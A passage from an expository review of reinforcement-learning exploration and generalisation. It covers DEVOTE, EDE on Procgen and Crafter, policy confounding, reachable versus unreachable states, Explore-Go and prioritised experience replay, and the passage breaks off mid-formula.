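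The remaining fault is in the networks that act on the estimate. As the agent explores, the uncertain region moves, so the exploring policy has to keep changing direction. Networks can lose the ability to adapt after long training, and many of their units become almost inactive. The repair is a soft reset, which periodically mixes the weights of the exploration networks with fresh random ones but does not reset the base network. In a U-shaped maze, agents with and without resets both began by exploring near the start. By 500,000 steps, the agent with resets had moved into the other corridor, while the one without had stalled, though half the maze was still new to it. Inactive units don't fully explain the stalling, since moderate resets removed nearly all of them and the agent still explored too little.

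In tests without any task reward, DEVOTE covered more of a spiral maze and more of a simulated running robot's range of speeds than the alternatives did, and it matched the best of them on a grid task. The alternatives' results varied by task. RND helped on the grid and the robot but failed in the spiral maze. Thompson sampling with randomised priors did well in the maze but added little elsewhere. In another task, a four-legged robot earned reward for moving towards a goal behind a wall. DEVOTE found the way round the wall and earned the highest return, and RND was the only alternative that reached the goal.

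These comparisons probably make DEVOTE look somewhat better than it is. The paper sets the length scale separately for each environment after a preliminary search. The best value was 1 in the spiral maze and 7.5 for the running robot, and the choice strongly affected how much the agent explored in both. The agents also received compact descriptions of the state, such as positions and speeds, for which distance is a reasonable measure of similarity. Camera images would need a different kind of prior, which the paper leaves to later work. The exploration scores measure coverage and reward in the environments where the agents trained, so they do not show how the agents would cope with a changed environment.

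## Does seeking out uncertain states in training make an agent more robust?

Seeking out uncertain states made agents much more robust in the five-by-five grid. Jiang and colleagues trained Q-learning agents from the corner (0, 0) and tested them from (0, 4). The agents differed only in how they explored. Some were epsilon-greedy, making a random move with probability $\varepsilon$ and otherwise taking the action with the highest Q-value. The others used the count-based upper confidence bound, with a bonus of strength $c$.

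For each kind, they tried ten values of $\varepsilon$ or $c$, with 100 runs of 1,000 episodes per value, and reported the value with the best average test return. An episode ended at the goal or after 250 moves. In tests, the agents stopped exploring and always took the action with the highest Q-value.

Both kinds of agent soon found the best route from the training corner. From the test corner, the epsilon-greedy agents did much worse, and their results varied widely from run to run. The agents with the bonus found an optimal route in nearly every run.

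### Why the training score hid the difference

The agent has to rank the right action highest in only four cells to solve the training task, all on the edge where every episode begins, but in eight cells in a row to solve the test. A single bad cell can greatly reduce the total reward, because an agent that ranks walking into a wall highest will keep doing it until the episode ends. Its total is then 250 × −0.04 = −10, compared with a best possible total of 1.72. A few bad entries in the table are enough to explain both the low average and the large spread.

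The epsilon-greedy agent always starts its random moves from the same corner, and the episode ends as soon as it reaches the goal four cells away. More randomness doesn't fix this. Even with the best value of $\varepsilon$, 0.9, which made it move at random almost all the time, it did far worse than the agent with the bonus.

The best value of $c$ was 45, which is also extreme. At that value, an action tried 100 times in the first 1,000 steps gets a bonus of about 12, six times the reward for reaching the goal, so the agent must have spent much of its training evening out how often it tried each action. Both winning agents therefore explored a lot, but only this one did so systematically.

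Theory gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Jiang and colleagues cite a result that the number of steps Q-learning needs to get every value right is inversely proportional to how often the agent visits the rarest state-action pair. Outside the goal, the grid has 96 such pairs. If the agent spreads its moves evenly, each pair gets about 1% of them. If some pair in the far corner gets only 0.01%, learning takes about 100 times as long. (The theorem assumes a fixed exploring policy and a world without separate episodes, so it only approximates this experiment.)

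Some of the difference probably comes from the learning rule. The step size starts at 0.05 and shrinks with the square root of time, so after 10,000 steps it is 0.0005, and the agent learns very little about cells it first reaches late in training. Q-learning also passes information back only one cell per visit. Jiang and colleagues tried two methods that learn from whole trajectories, a policy gradient and Sarsa(λ), with simple random exploration. Both beat epsilon-greedy Q-learning in the test, though neither matched the agent with the bonus.

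### Wind, and the comparison with DAgger

An appendix to the same paper changes the dynamics instead of the starting cell. The grid is now seven by seven, and the agent starts from the same place in training and in the test. But in the test, a gust of wind has a 40% chance of blowing it two cells off course. The count-based bonus again did better than epsilon-greedy exploration, although every method did worse than before and varied more, partly because the wind is random.

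Jiang and colleagues come closest to testing recovery directly in an experiment where the agent sets off on a familiar route, is knocked off it, and has to reach the goal from wherever it lands. The five-by-five grid tests part of the same skill, since the agent starts in a cell it would not normally have reached. In their larger experiments, on video games, they recorded only total scores and did not push agents into bad states to see whether they could recover.

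So the claim that exploration teaches recovery, much as DAgger does, rests on the two grids and an illustration. The illustration is a simplified version of bigfish, a Procgen game where the player is a fish that eats smaller fish and avoids larger ones. In the training level, a short route upwards leads to food, and a longer one goes down and to the right. In a test level where a big fish blocks the way up, an agent that has tried only the short route will swim into it. An agent that has also tried the longer route recognises a state from that route and turns right.

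The analogy with DAgger is also imperfect. DAgger trains the agent on the states that its own mistakes lead to, and an expert provides the right actions. An exploration bonus leads the agent to states with little data, which may not be the ones it later reaches by mistake, and the agent has to find the right action by trial and error.

In a small grid the agent can cover everything, so the difference hardly matters, but it can matter a great deal on a real robot. *Learning to Fold* (2026), a report on a prizewinning entry in a robot folding contest, describes several attempts to add exploration to a policy trained with reinforcement learning. The perturbations mostly made the robot's movements worse and did not produce useful recovery moves, so the team relied on DAgger on the real robot. Those perturbations seem closer to random moves than to a bonus for epistemic uncertainty, so this is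 only weak evidence against the bonus.

### EDE, step by step

A table of visit counts doesn't work for video games, so Jiang and colleagues built a version for deep networks, *Exploration via Distributional Ensemble* (EDE). It extends QR-DQN, a variant of the deep Q-network that predicts quantiles of the return instead of just its average.

1. One network turns the screen image into a list of features. Five heads read these features, and each predicts 200 quantiles of the return for every action.
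2. The average of all the predictions for an action is its Q-value. The disagreement between heads, measured quantile by quantile, gives the epistemic standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}$.
3. Sixty-four workers play the game in parallel with the same networks. Worker $k$ of $K$ picks the action with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a)+\varphi\,\lambda^{1+\alpha k/(K-1)}\,\sigma_{\text{epistemic}}(s,a)$$

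4. All the workers put their experience into one shared memory. Each head then trains on its own random batch from that memory. Only one head, chosen at random each time, also updates the shared features, which would otherwise change faster than the heads.

With the published settings ($\varphi=30$, $\lambda=0.6$, $\alpha=7$), the coefficient on the uncertainty ranges from about 18 for the most exploratory worker to about 0.5 for the least exploratory. Suppose one action has a Q-value of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and another has a Q-value of 4 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The most exploratory worker scores them at 6.8 and 7.6 and chooses the second action, while the least exploratory worker scores them at 5.05 and 4.1 and chooses the first.

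Jiang and colleagues call this spread of coefficients temporally equalized exploration. It addresses forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned about states that it stops seeing. This is a risk once the agent plays well, because most of its new data then comes from good play. With different coefficients, some workers keep visiting unusual states while others practise the good policy. With the ensemble, each training step takes about two and a half times as long as in plain QR-DQN.

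### Procgen

The main test covers all 16 Procgen games, with the usual 200 training levels and 25 million steps of play on easy difficulty. Jiang and colleagues ran each method five times per game with different random seeds. They chose the settings specific to EDE on bigfish alone and kept them for the other games.

Procgen scores are usually normalised so that 0 is about the level of an agent that learned nothing useful and 1 is the maximum. EDE's median normalised score across games was almost three times that of QR-DQN, and its interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was more than twice as high. On the plain mean, EDE was roughly level with IDAAC, then the best method on Procgen. IDAAC builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a popular algorithm that adjusts the probabilities of actions directly instead of deriving them from Q-values. Jiang and colleagues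 call these results state-of-the-art in their preprint but "strong performance" in the published abstract, which seems the fairer description.

The averages hide very large differences between games. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) works out the score a player would get by pressing buttons at random in eight of the games, which helps in interpreting the raw scores. The table shows six of these random scores beside Jiang and colleagues' results for PPO and EDE.

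| Game | Random play, new levels | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigfish | 0.8 | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| Dodgeball | 0.5 | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| Starpilot | 1.7 | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Coinrun | 3.3 | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Heist | 3.2 | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 1.2 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

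In dodgeball, EDE scored four times IDAAC's 3.2. In miner, it learned nothing useful, even on the training levels. EDE's average score on new levels was higher than PPO's in eight of the 16 games and lower in the other eight. Jiang and colleagues note that every method based on Q-values does badly in miner, heist, maze and chaser. They think this is because these games need planning over long horizons.

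### Which part of EDE does the work?

EDE combines a bonus for epistemic uncertainty with workers that explore to different degrees, and either could explain the gains. Jiang and colleagues tested each addition to QR-DQN alone, then both together. Giving the workers different rates of random moves, with no measure of uncertainty, produced varied data but the weakest result of the three. The uncertainty bonus with the same coefficient for every worker did better, and combining the two did best. Varied data therefore helps, but it does not replace estimating where the agent lacks data.

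The kind of uncertainty the bonus measures also matters. QR-DQN scored significantly worse on both the training levels and the new ones when its bonus used total uncertainty instead of only the epistemic part. Two methods that add ensembles to ordinary DQN, and so can't separate epistemic uncertainty from the rest, did worse than DQN with plain random exploration, even though both methods are competitive on Atari.

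The likely reason is the variation between Procgen's levels, which looks like noise to an agent that can't tell which level it is in. A bonus for total uncertainty keeps rewarding the agent for seeking out that noise. Atari has much less of this variation because each game is always the same.

Other ways of exploring brought smaller gains. Repeating the same random action for several steps helped QR-DQN only marginally. NoisyNet, which adds trainable noise to the network's weights, was the best of the alternatives but still performed worse than EDE. Jiang and colleagues note that NoisyNet also explores less as it learns, and they suspect that this adaptivity is what the better methods share.

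These ablations are good evidence that directed exploration raised the scores, but they don't show why. A bonus might lead the agent to learn about states that matter only in new levels, as in the grid, or it might just help the agent learn the training levels faster.

### Crafter

Crafter is a two-dimensional survival game in the style of Minecraft, with a new world in every episode. The agent gathers materials, makes tools and fights off monsters, and its score summarises how often it unlocks each of 22 achievements. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the DQN variant it modifies. PPO scored 4.6%, and DreamerV2, which learns a model of the world, scored 10.0%. A specialised network with about a hundred times as many parameters as EDE scored 12.1%.

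Jiang and colleagues attribute the gain over Rainbow largely to exploration. That is plausible, but their appendix shows that their agent also differs from Rainbow in how it represents returns, in using batches twice as large, and in not using prioritised replay (a rule that trains more often on surprising experiences). Crafter also has no separate test worlds, and they say it tests only the ability to learn across very many environments, not generalisation to new ones.

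Later results suggest that exploration is less essential here. *Discovering Hierarchical Achievements in Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning* (Moon, Yeom and colleagues, 2023) reports that a larger network and better normalisation raised PPO's score from 8.17% to 15.60% without an exploration bonus. That is well above EDE's score on the same budget of a million steps.

Matthews, Beukman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Craftax* that the small budget of training steps has turned Crafter into a test of how quickly an agent learns. They rewrote the game to run about 250 times faster and trained a plain PPO agent for a billion steps, and it averaged 90% of the maximum reward. They also built a much harder version with dungeons and magic. Agents trained on that version with any of three exploration bonuses, including random network distillation, made no material progress even with a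 billion steps.

Seeking novelty without task reward achieves little in Crafter. In *Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021), which introduced the game, random network distillation alone scored 2.0%, compared with 1.6% for random play.

### Do better scores mean better robustness?

An agent can score higher on new levels because it plays better on all levels. To check for this, Jiang and colleagues compared seven earlier algorithms, all based on PPO, and found that in many Procgen games the ones that did best on training levels also did best on new ones. In those games, each extra point on training levels came with nearly one extra point on new levels. They accept that exploration may help partly by improving play on all levels, and say this could be true alongside the explanation from the grid.

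Their per-game results fit a mixture of the two. In bigfish, PPO and EDE both lost about 5.5 points on new levels, but that was 60% of PPO's training score and only 20% of EDE's. Dodgeball looks similar, so EDE's skill carried over much better in these two games. In climber, EDE scored 10.0 on the training levels to PPO's 6.9, but on new levels they were practically equal, at 5.7 and 5.6. EDE also had better training scores in ninja and jumper, with almost no benefit on new levels.

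The drop in performance from training levels to new ones is larger for EDE than for PPO in seven of the 16 games, smaller in seven and equal in two. The two methods differ in much more than exploration, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of EDE's exploration bonus. But if exploration reliably made agents robust to new levels, one would expect EDE to have the smaller drop in more of the games.

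The size of the drop from training levels to new ones can also be misleading. EDE's score falls by only 0.4 points in miner because it was already very low on the training levels. Heist is more worrying because EDE appears to do worse than random play on new levels. The game gives a reward of 10 for a completed level and 0 otherwise, so EDE completed about 72% of its training levels and 15% of new ones. Random play completes about 32% of new levels in Keshari's measurements. The two studies used different test set-ups, but the difference is large.

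Keshari found that trained PPO agents can do worse than random play. The agents scored 5.93 in miner when they drew actions from their learned probabilities, but only 0.60, about half the score of random play, when they always took the most probable action. Keshari suggests that an agent that always makes the same choice in the same state can repeat a failing move forever, while random moves would eventually get it out of that state.

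EDE's test agent takes its best action 95% of the time and a random one otherwise, so the same thing could be happening in heist. If so, the agent gets stuck in new levels, which is the failure that exploration in training was supposed to prevent. Nobody seems to have examined EDE's behaviour closely enough to confirm this.

### Better generalisation without better exploration

Researchers have since improved Procgen scores by changing the network rather than the exploration method. In *Impoola*, Trumpp, Schäfftlein and colleagues (2025) added a single layer that averages each feature over the whole image, so the agent's choices depend less on exactly where things appear on the screen. With PPO, their largest network scored 17% higher on new levels than the standard network, with 35% fewer parameters. The layer also helped a DQN agent.

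On the easy setting, the two PPO agents performed similarly on the training levels but differed more on new ones, so most of this gain was in generalisation. Such a gain is harder to show for EDE.

*Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) improves PPO's generalisation in four Procgen games by penalising needlessly complex policies. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) reports better scores than PPO from a Q-learning method that keeps value estimates from growing out of control. This result is particularly relevant to EDE because it suggests that poor exploration is not the only thing that has held Q-learning back on Procgen.

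There is also some evidence that exploration and larger networks work best together. In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) started from VSOP, an algorithm that uses dropout to explore. They gave it the last 16 frames instead of one, layers that process those frames as video, and twice as many filters. Its mean normalised score on new levels rose from 0.42 to 0.64. (Jiang is also the first author of the EDE paper.)

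When they gave PPO a smaller version of the same upgrade, it did not gain in the same way and got worse in some games. They conjecture that PPO doesn't collect enough new information for a larger network to use, so the network memorises repetitive data instead. They did not tune PPO for the new network or test the number of frames separately from the network's width. Trumpp and colleagues' results show that PPO can benefit from a better network without help from exploration, so the conjecture can't hold for every change of architecture.

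VSOP's results are the closest thing to an independent confirmation of EDE. *ReLU to the Rescue* (2023), which introduced VSOP, reports that VSOP beat EDE on three of the summary scores and takes this as further support for the idea that exploration helps generalisation. But the comparison used the scores Jiang and colleagues had published, so it doesn't replicate EDE. VSOP also changes how the agent learns from good and bad outcomes, and it explores using dropout, which produces a spread of predictions that need not shrink as data accumulates. It is therefore hard to say how much of VSOP's success comes from seeking out uncertain states.

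### Blocking the usual path

A more direct test of robustness is to train an agent and then put something in its way. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, did this with a simulated robot arm. Their agents maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r]+\alpha H(d^{\pi})$$

where $d^{\pi}$ describes how often the policy $\pi$ visits each state, and the entropy $H$ is larger when the visits are more spread out. After training, the researchers placed an obstacle on the best path. Agents trained in this way often got round it. Agents trained for reward alone, or for randomness in their choice of actions, mostly kept to one path and failed when it was blocked.

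This supports the idea that broad coverage in training helps when the environment changes, but the mechanism differs from EDE's. A bonus for epistemic uncertainty fades as data accumulates, so the agent can end up preferring one route while still knowing the alternatives well. The entropy term never fades, so the finished policy uses several routes. If it splits its attempts evenly between two routes and an obstacle blocks one, it still succeeds about half the time without detecting the obstacle or learning anything new.

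Ashlag and colleagues also prove that training for state entropy is exactly equivalent to preparing for a certain set of worst-case changes in the reward. For changes in the dynamics, such as an obstacle, they prove only a lower bound on performance and show that no entropy term can match the worst case exactly. Training for state entropy can also do arbitrarily large harm when the goal is to avoid rare bad outcomes. Its benefit shrinks when the agent has few trial runs for estimating how its visits are spread across states.

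Armengol Urpí, Vlastelica and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemically-guided forward-backward exploration*, directly tested whether exploration guided by epistemic uncertainty helps an agent handle changes in its task. Their agent explores without a fixed goal and must then produce a good policy for any reward function it is given. Exploring where its value estimates were most uncertain let it learn good policies from less data than other exploration methods needed. The environment stayed the same, so the agent could have visited every state that the new tasks required while exploring.

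## Why would exploring the training environments help in places the agent could never have visited?

During training, the agent could have visited the test corner of the five-by-five grid, but not a new Procgen level. EDE, the exploration method of Jiang and colleagues, still did well on new levels of some games. If exploration helped there, it did so by changing what the network learned from the training levels.

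### Habits that hold only on the usual path

An agent that always follows the same route can come to rely on cues that are true only on that route. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) call this policy confounding in *Bad Habits*. In one of their examples, the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal once, at the start, and can remember it. It then crosses the maze and gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal of the same colour or −1 for entering the other. It also gets −0.1 for each step.

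Several routes are equally short, but the agent tends to settle on one for each signal, going along the top of the maze for green and along the bottom for purple. Its position then reveals the signal, so its network can stop using its memory of the signal without losing any reward. In the test, a patch of ice in the middle of the maze pushes the agent from one row to the other, and the agent can no longer pick the right goal.

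For the formal definition, let $\Phi(s)$ be the part of the state that the agent's network uses. The policy $\pi$ confounds $\Phi$ if, for some state and action,

$$R^{\pi}(\Phi(s),a)\neq R^{\pi}(\mathrm{do}(\Phi(s)),a)$$

or if the same mismatch appears in the probabilities of what comes next. The left side is the reward when the agent's own policy brings it to this position. On the right, "do" means that something else puts the agent there. At the green goal, the left side is +1, because the agent only goes there after a green signal. The right side could be +1 or −1.

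The agent in the grid failed because it had never learned about the far corner, whereas the agents that Suau and colleagues trained with PPO learned the right behaviour and then lost it. Their scores in the icy maze rose at first, then fell once they had settled on their routes. Exploring early in training is therefore not enough if the agent later practises only the route it settled on.

DQN kept performing optimally in both versions of the maze. PPO is on-policy, so it learns only from what the current policy does, while DQN is off-policy and also learns from a replay buffer, which stores experience from earlier policies. When the researchers cut the buffer from 100,000 steps to 10,000, DQN's score on the ice fell too. Keeping 10% of DQN's moves random until the end of training prevented this drop, and replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones prevented it in PPO.

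Random moves were not enough in Key2Door, a corridor where the agent must fetch a key near the start before going to a door at the far end. In the test, the agent starts near the door without the key, and if it assumes from its position that it has the key, it walks straight to the door. Random moves may not have helped because the agent usually had the key by the time it got near the door in training. In a version where training starts close to the key, even an agent that moves completely at random has the key on 83% of its visits to the cell beside the door.

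Suau and colleagues suggest large buffers, continued exploration and randomised simulators, but say they have no complete answer. Buffer size is limited, exploration can be dangerous outside a simulator, and too much noise changes which policy is best.

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, found another partial remedy in how on-policy methods scale their updates. These methods make an action more likely in proportion to how well it turned out. They can measure this by the Q-value or by the advantage, which is the Q-value minus $V$, the average value of the agent's situation under its current policy. If the network ignores the key, $V$ averages over the cases with and without it. The advantage then equals

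$$A(s,a)=\bigl(1-P(s,a\mid\Phi(s))\bigr)\bigl(Q(s,a)-\tilde Q\bigr)$$

Here $P$ is how often this exact state and action occur among all the cases the network treats as the same, and $\tilde Q$ is the average value of the other cases. The first factor shrinks the updates for common cases and barely changes those for rare ones. The table shows what happens beside the door in Key2Door as the policy improves.

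| Probability of taking the best action | Probability of having the key | Advantage of moving to the door with the key | Advantage of moving to the door without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.832 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.982 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.999 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

The Q-values of these two moves stay at 1 and 0. An agent that learns from Q-values gets a full-sized update towards the door every time it arrives with the key, and no update when it tries the door without the key. With advantages, the first update shrinks almost to zero, and the rare mistake of trying the door without the key gets a strong correction. But the agent gets this correction only if it makes the mistake in training, and by the last row it hardly ever does.

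In all three toy environments from the first study, agents that learned from advantages coped with the altered version, while agents that learned from Q-values did poorly. Most PPO implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard size, which cancels the effect. Suau suspects that this is why PPO failed in the earlier study, and found that agents with the rescaling failed again. The remedy may not work in more complex environments.

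### Reachable and unreachable states

All these tests put the agent in situations it could have met in training. *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer, 2023) calls a state reachable if some sequence of actions has a non-zero chance of leading to it from a training start, even if the agent never goes there. Every other state is unreachable. A context is reachable if it begins in a reachable state.

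An agent cannot leave the reachable set by acting, so a policy that is optimal in every reachable state is also optimal in every reachable context. Even a table of values would be enough to achieve this. The guarantee covers the far corner of the five-by-five grid, but not unreachable contexts, where an agent could fail completely despite acting perfectly in every state it could have met in training.

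The definition is easiest to apply when the agent's observation shows everything that affects rewards and dynamics. The first observation then identifies the layout and the goal, so a new context is a new starting state. Unreachable contexts can still resemble the training contexts, because in this research the training and test contexts come from the same distribution. This makes the problem easier than, for example, driving on a kind of road surface that was absent from training.

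In their first experiment, Weltevrede and colleagues trained DQN agents on 40 starting states in a small grid of four rooms, with 100 runs per setting. They varied how long the agents took to phase out random moves, from 50,000 steps to the full 500,000, and kept all of the agents' experience in the replay buffer. Longer exploration hardly changed the training scores, but it improved the test scores, both from new starting positions that the agents could have reached during training and in rooms with new doorways, which they could never have reached.

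They then froze the early layers of the trained networks and retrained the rest only on data from the best routes. The agents recovered their original test scores, which were better for agents that had explored for longer. The features learned by the early layers therefore seem to explain the gain in this grid, although Jiang and colleagues had argued that exploration does more than improve a network's features.

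### A cross with four colours

A later example shows why extra states might produce better features. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) place an agent at the end of one arm of a cross and reward it for reaching the centre. Each of the four training contexts has a different starting arm and background colour.

Suppose the agent starts at the top when the background is blue. The best route then goes only down, and each other colour is paired with a different direction. Along these routes, colour and position each predict the right action perfectly. A network can get a full training score using either cue, but the colour rule is useless on a white background. PPO agents learned all four training contexts but did not reliably solve the white ones.

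The agent can reach all four arms on every colour, because a sideways move at the end of one arm takes it to the end of the next. The best routes cover only a quarter of these states. If the agent trains evenly on all of them, each colour appears equally often with each direction, so colour doesn't help the network predict the right action, but position still predicts it every time. Agents that trained on this wider set learned more slowly but did much better on white.

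Exploration resembles data augmentation, a standard technique in image recognition. Programmers add altered copies of the training images, such as recoloured or cropped ones, with the same labels, so that the network learns to ignore those changes. The top of the cross on red is in effect a recoloured copy of the top on blue, with the same correct action. But exploration can only supply variation that the training contexts already contain. If all four crosses had been blue, exploring them would not have shown the agent that colour is irrelevant.

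Experiments with a simulated robot arm give a sense of the effect's size. In *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2025) trained new networks to copy a finished agent's policy, a method called distillation. The arm had to reach a target from four shoulder positions, each with its own starting pose, and the test used new positions. Copies trained on the original recordings had an average test score of 0.39. Adding recordings from other poses at the same four shoulder positions raised the average to 0.48 when the researchers chose poses to fill in the missing rotations, and to 0.49 when they chose poses at random.

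The agents still earned over 1.1 in training, so most of the gap remained. In a simpler version with a single pose, increasing the number of training contexts from two to four to eight raised the test score from 0.39 to 0.78 to 1.11. The two versions aren't directly comparable, but when new contexts are available, they probably help more than extra states from old ones.

### When the extra states have wrong values

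Exploration can also give the network bad information, because the Bellman update trains one estimate on another. Suppose the agent is two steps from a goal worth 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Moving one step closer should be worth 0.9. If the network has barely trained on the closer cell and estimates its value at 0.3, the update's target is 0.27.

Such errors tend to disappear on a route that the agent repeats, because it keeps taking the next action and seeing the result. An exploring agent often takes a different action from the one its policy would choose, so it may not find out how good the policy's choice was. It also visits many states too rarely to correct the estimates there.

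A wrong value estimate can create a new false cue. Suppose one trains the network to move right from the top of the red cross. It has learned to move down from the top of the other coloured crosses, so it can only fit the error by making its choice depend on colour as well as position. Training on the extra state still weakens the old link between red and a single direction, so the overall effect could be good or bad.

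In *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation*, Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues (2024) added a small share of random moves to DQN's replay buffer in Four Rooms, a larger version of the four-room grid. Test scores rose slightly and training scores hardly changed, but the value estimates became less accurate on average across the reachable states.

### Explore first, then do the task

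Explore-Go is their attempt to get the extra states without the bad values. At the start of each training episode, the method draws a number of steps $k$ at random between 0 and a maximum $K$. For those $k$ steps, a separate policy explores and ignores the task reward. The main agent then takes over and treats wherever it finds itself as the start of its episode. It learns only from what happens after that, although the discarded steps can train the exploration policy. (The name is a twist on Go-Explore, an earlier method that returns to a promising state before exploring.)

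The main agent follows its own policy from the new start, so it learns what that policy's choices lead to. Explore-Go changes only the starting states, so it also works with on-policy methods such as PPO. It is closer to recovery practice than an exploration bonus, because the agent repeatedly has to complete the task from places where it would not normally be. As with a bonus, though, the agent's own mistakes may lead it to places other than those where it practised.

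Exploration uses up steps that the agent could otherwise learn from. In the DQN experiments on Four Rooms, $K$ was 50 and an episode lasted at most 100 steps, so exploration took up as many as half the available steps. Results were not very sensitive to $K$, but they got worse at the extremes, because the agent rarely gets far from its usual starts when $K$ is small and has few steps left to learn from when it is large.

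### Coverage against accuracy in Four Rooms

In Four Rooms, the agent sees the whole map and earns a reward for reaching the goal. Weltevrede and colleagues trained agents on 200 contexts that differed in the doorways, the goal and the starting position, then tested the agents on 200 unreachable contexts with new doorway layouts. They ran each method 20 times for eight million steps per run, counting the steps that Explore-Go discards.

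The exploration policy earned a count-based bonus of $1/\sqrt{N}$ only the first time it tried an action in a given state in each episode. Adding Explore-Go improved the test scores of both DQN and PPO, even though it made PPO learn more slowly and do worse in training.

To test continuous exploration, the researchers combined a count-based bonus with one component of EDE, its parallel workers that keep exploring to different degrees. These agents tried more of the reachable state-action pairs than the Explore-Go agents did, but they generalised worse.

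Four Rooms is small enough that the researchers could calculate the true value of every reachable state. The continuously exploring agents' value estimates were much less accurate than those of the Explore-Go agents, and only slowly became as accurate as plain DQN's. With a bonus 50 times as strong, plain DQN covered more states and its buffer became more varied, but its value estimates did not become more accurate, and it generalised worse than Explore-Go.

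This doesn't prove that accuracy made the difference, because the methods also train on different mixtures of states. A more direct test put the discarded exploration steps back into Explore-Go's replay buffer, and the value estimates became less accurate and the test scores fell. Weltevrede and colleagues accept that even this test does not fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

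The distillation study adds some independent support because it used the same states with different labels. Weltevrede and colleagues started from a PPO agent trained with Explore-Go, which averaged 0.92 in its Four Rooms training contexts and 0.74 in new ones. They made a dataset from equal parts of this agent's trajectories and those of a pure exploration policy. New networks trained to match the agent's preferences in all these states generalised better than networks trained only on the agent's own trajectories.

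When the networks instead copied the recorded actions, the mixed dataset did considerably worse. Many of those actions came from the exploration policy, which wasn't trying to reach the goal. This is a cruder error than an inaccurate value estimate, but it shows that training on varied states can hurt performance if the labels are bad.

The best results came from recording the trained agent as it started from states that an exploration policy had reached. The averaged outputs of ten networks trained on these recordings generalised significantly better than the original agent. Collecting the recordings took only about 12% more steps than the agent's own training.

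### Larger environments

The benefit extends to some environments beyond small grids, but not all. In a maze from ViZDoom, a set of tasks built on the first-person game Doom, the agent searches for a green vest and sees only what is in front of it. The vest was in one of four places during training and could be in any of 14 during the test. Agents with and without Explore-Go did about equally well in training, but agents with Explore-Go did significantly better in the test.

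Weltevrede and colleagues also tested Explore-Go on two robot tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. In Reacher, an arm must touch a target, and in Finger Turn, a finger must rotate an object to a target position. When the agents received positions and speeds directly, Explore-Go had at most a slight advantage. When they received camera images, it clearly helped in Finger Turn but not in Reacher. The image-based agents already trained on randomly cropped pictures, so in Finger Turn the explored states seem to have provided a benefit beyond that of this data augmentation.

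The exploration policy in the robot tasks moved at random, as it did in the cross. These results therefore support starting from varied states, but they don't show that the agent needs to estimate its uncertainty to find those states.

The results on Procgen were less encouraging. In the first Explore-Go study, Weltevrede and colleagues trained PPO on the usual 200 levels of each game, with a separate agent exploring by random network distillation. With five runs per game, they saw no significant difference in 11 of the 16 games. Explore-Go looked slightly worse in chaser and ninja, and better in bigfish, plunder and starpilot.

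They suspect that the exploration agent was not good at finding new states. The three games that improved all contain objects that move by themselves, so the agent soon reaches a different state even if it stays still. If so, Explore-Go works only as well as its exploration policy, and poor exploration wastes steps that the main agent could have used. The later experiments deliberately used environments that are easy to explore, so they don't show whether better exploration would improve Explore-Go's results on Procgen.

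Weltevrede and colleagues acknowledge, as their main limitation, that most of their tasks involve reaching a target state. Such tasks suit Explore-Go well. In a maze, the agent can usually still reach the goal from wherever the exploration policy leaves it, so almost every state is a useful place to start. If exploring could use up fuel or break something the agent needs, the agent could not succeed from many of the new starting states and would learn little from them.

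## What does resampling add to exploration?

Explore-Go varies its starting states, which is a form of resampling. Resampling means changing how often training uses particular states, stored experiences or whole environments. Designers can resample at least four things.

| What the designer resamples | What changes | Can it add states the agent has never visited? |
|---|---|---|
| Stored transitions | Which past steps the network trains on | Not directly |
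| Starting states | Where new episodes begin | Yes, states within reach of the new starts |
| Environments | Which level the agent plays next | Yes, within the available levels |
| Other agents' behaviour | What the agent has to react to | Yes, including situations that ordinary behaviour rarely produces |

A transition is one step of experience, made up of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Suppose the agent in the five-by-five grid has entered the far corner once in 10,000 moves. Replay can train on that transition as often as on the whole route along the edge. But if the agent has never entered that corner, reweighting its memory can't supply the missing transition. Replay can still help indirectly, because better value estimates change where the agent goes next.

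### Replaying surprising transitions

DQN keeps its last million transitions and trains on random samples from them, using each one about eight times. Most of these transitions are routine, so Schaul, Quan and colleagues (2015), in *Prioritized Experience Replay*, proposed training more often on the surprising ones. They measure surprise by the temporal-difference (TD) error $\delta$, the bracketed part of the Bellman update, which is the difference between the old estimate and its new target.

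Transition $i$ gets the priority $p_i=|\delta_i|+\epsilon$, where a small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the priority above zero. The sampler then picks it with probability

$$P(i)=\frac{p_i^{\alpha}}{\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha=0$, every transition is equally likely to be sampled. Schaul and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.6, so a transition with ten times the priority of another is sampled about four times as often.

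Uneven sampling biases the value estimates. If an action sometimes turns out well and sometimes badly, and the agent replays the bad outcomes more often, its estimate for the action will be too low. To correct for this, the method multiplies each update by an importance weight,

$$w_i=\left(\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{1}{P(i)}\right)^{\beta}$$

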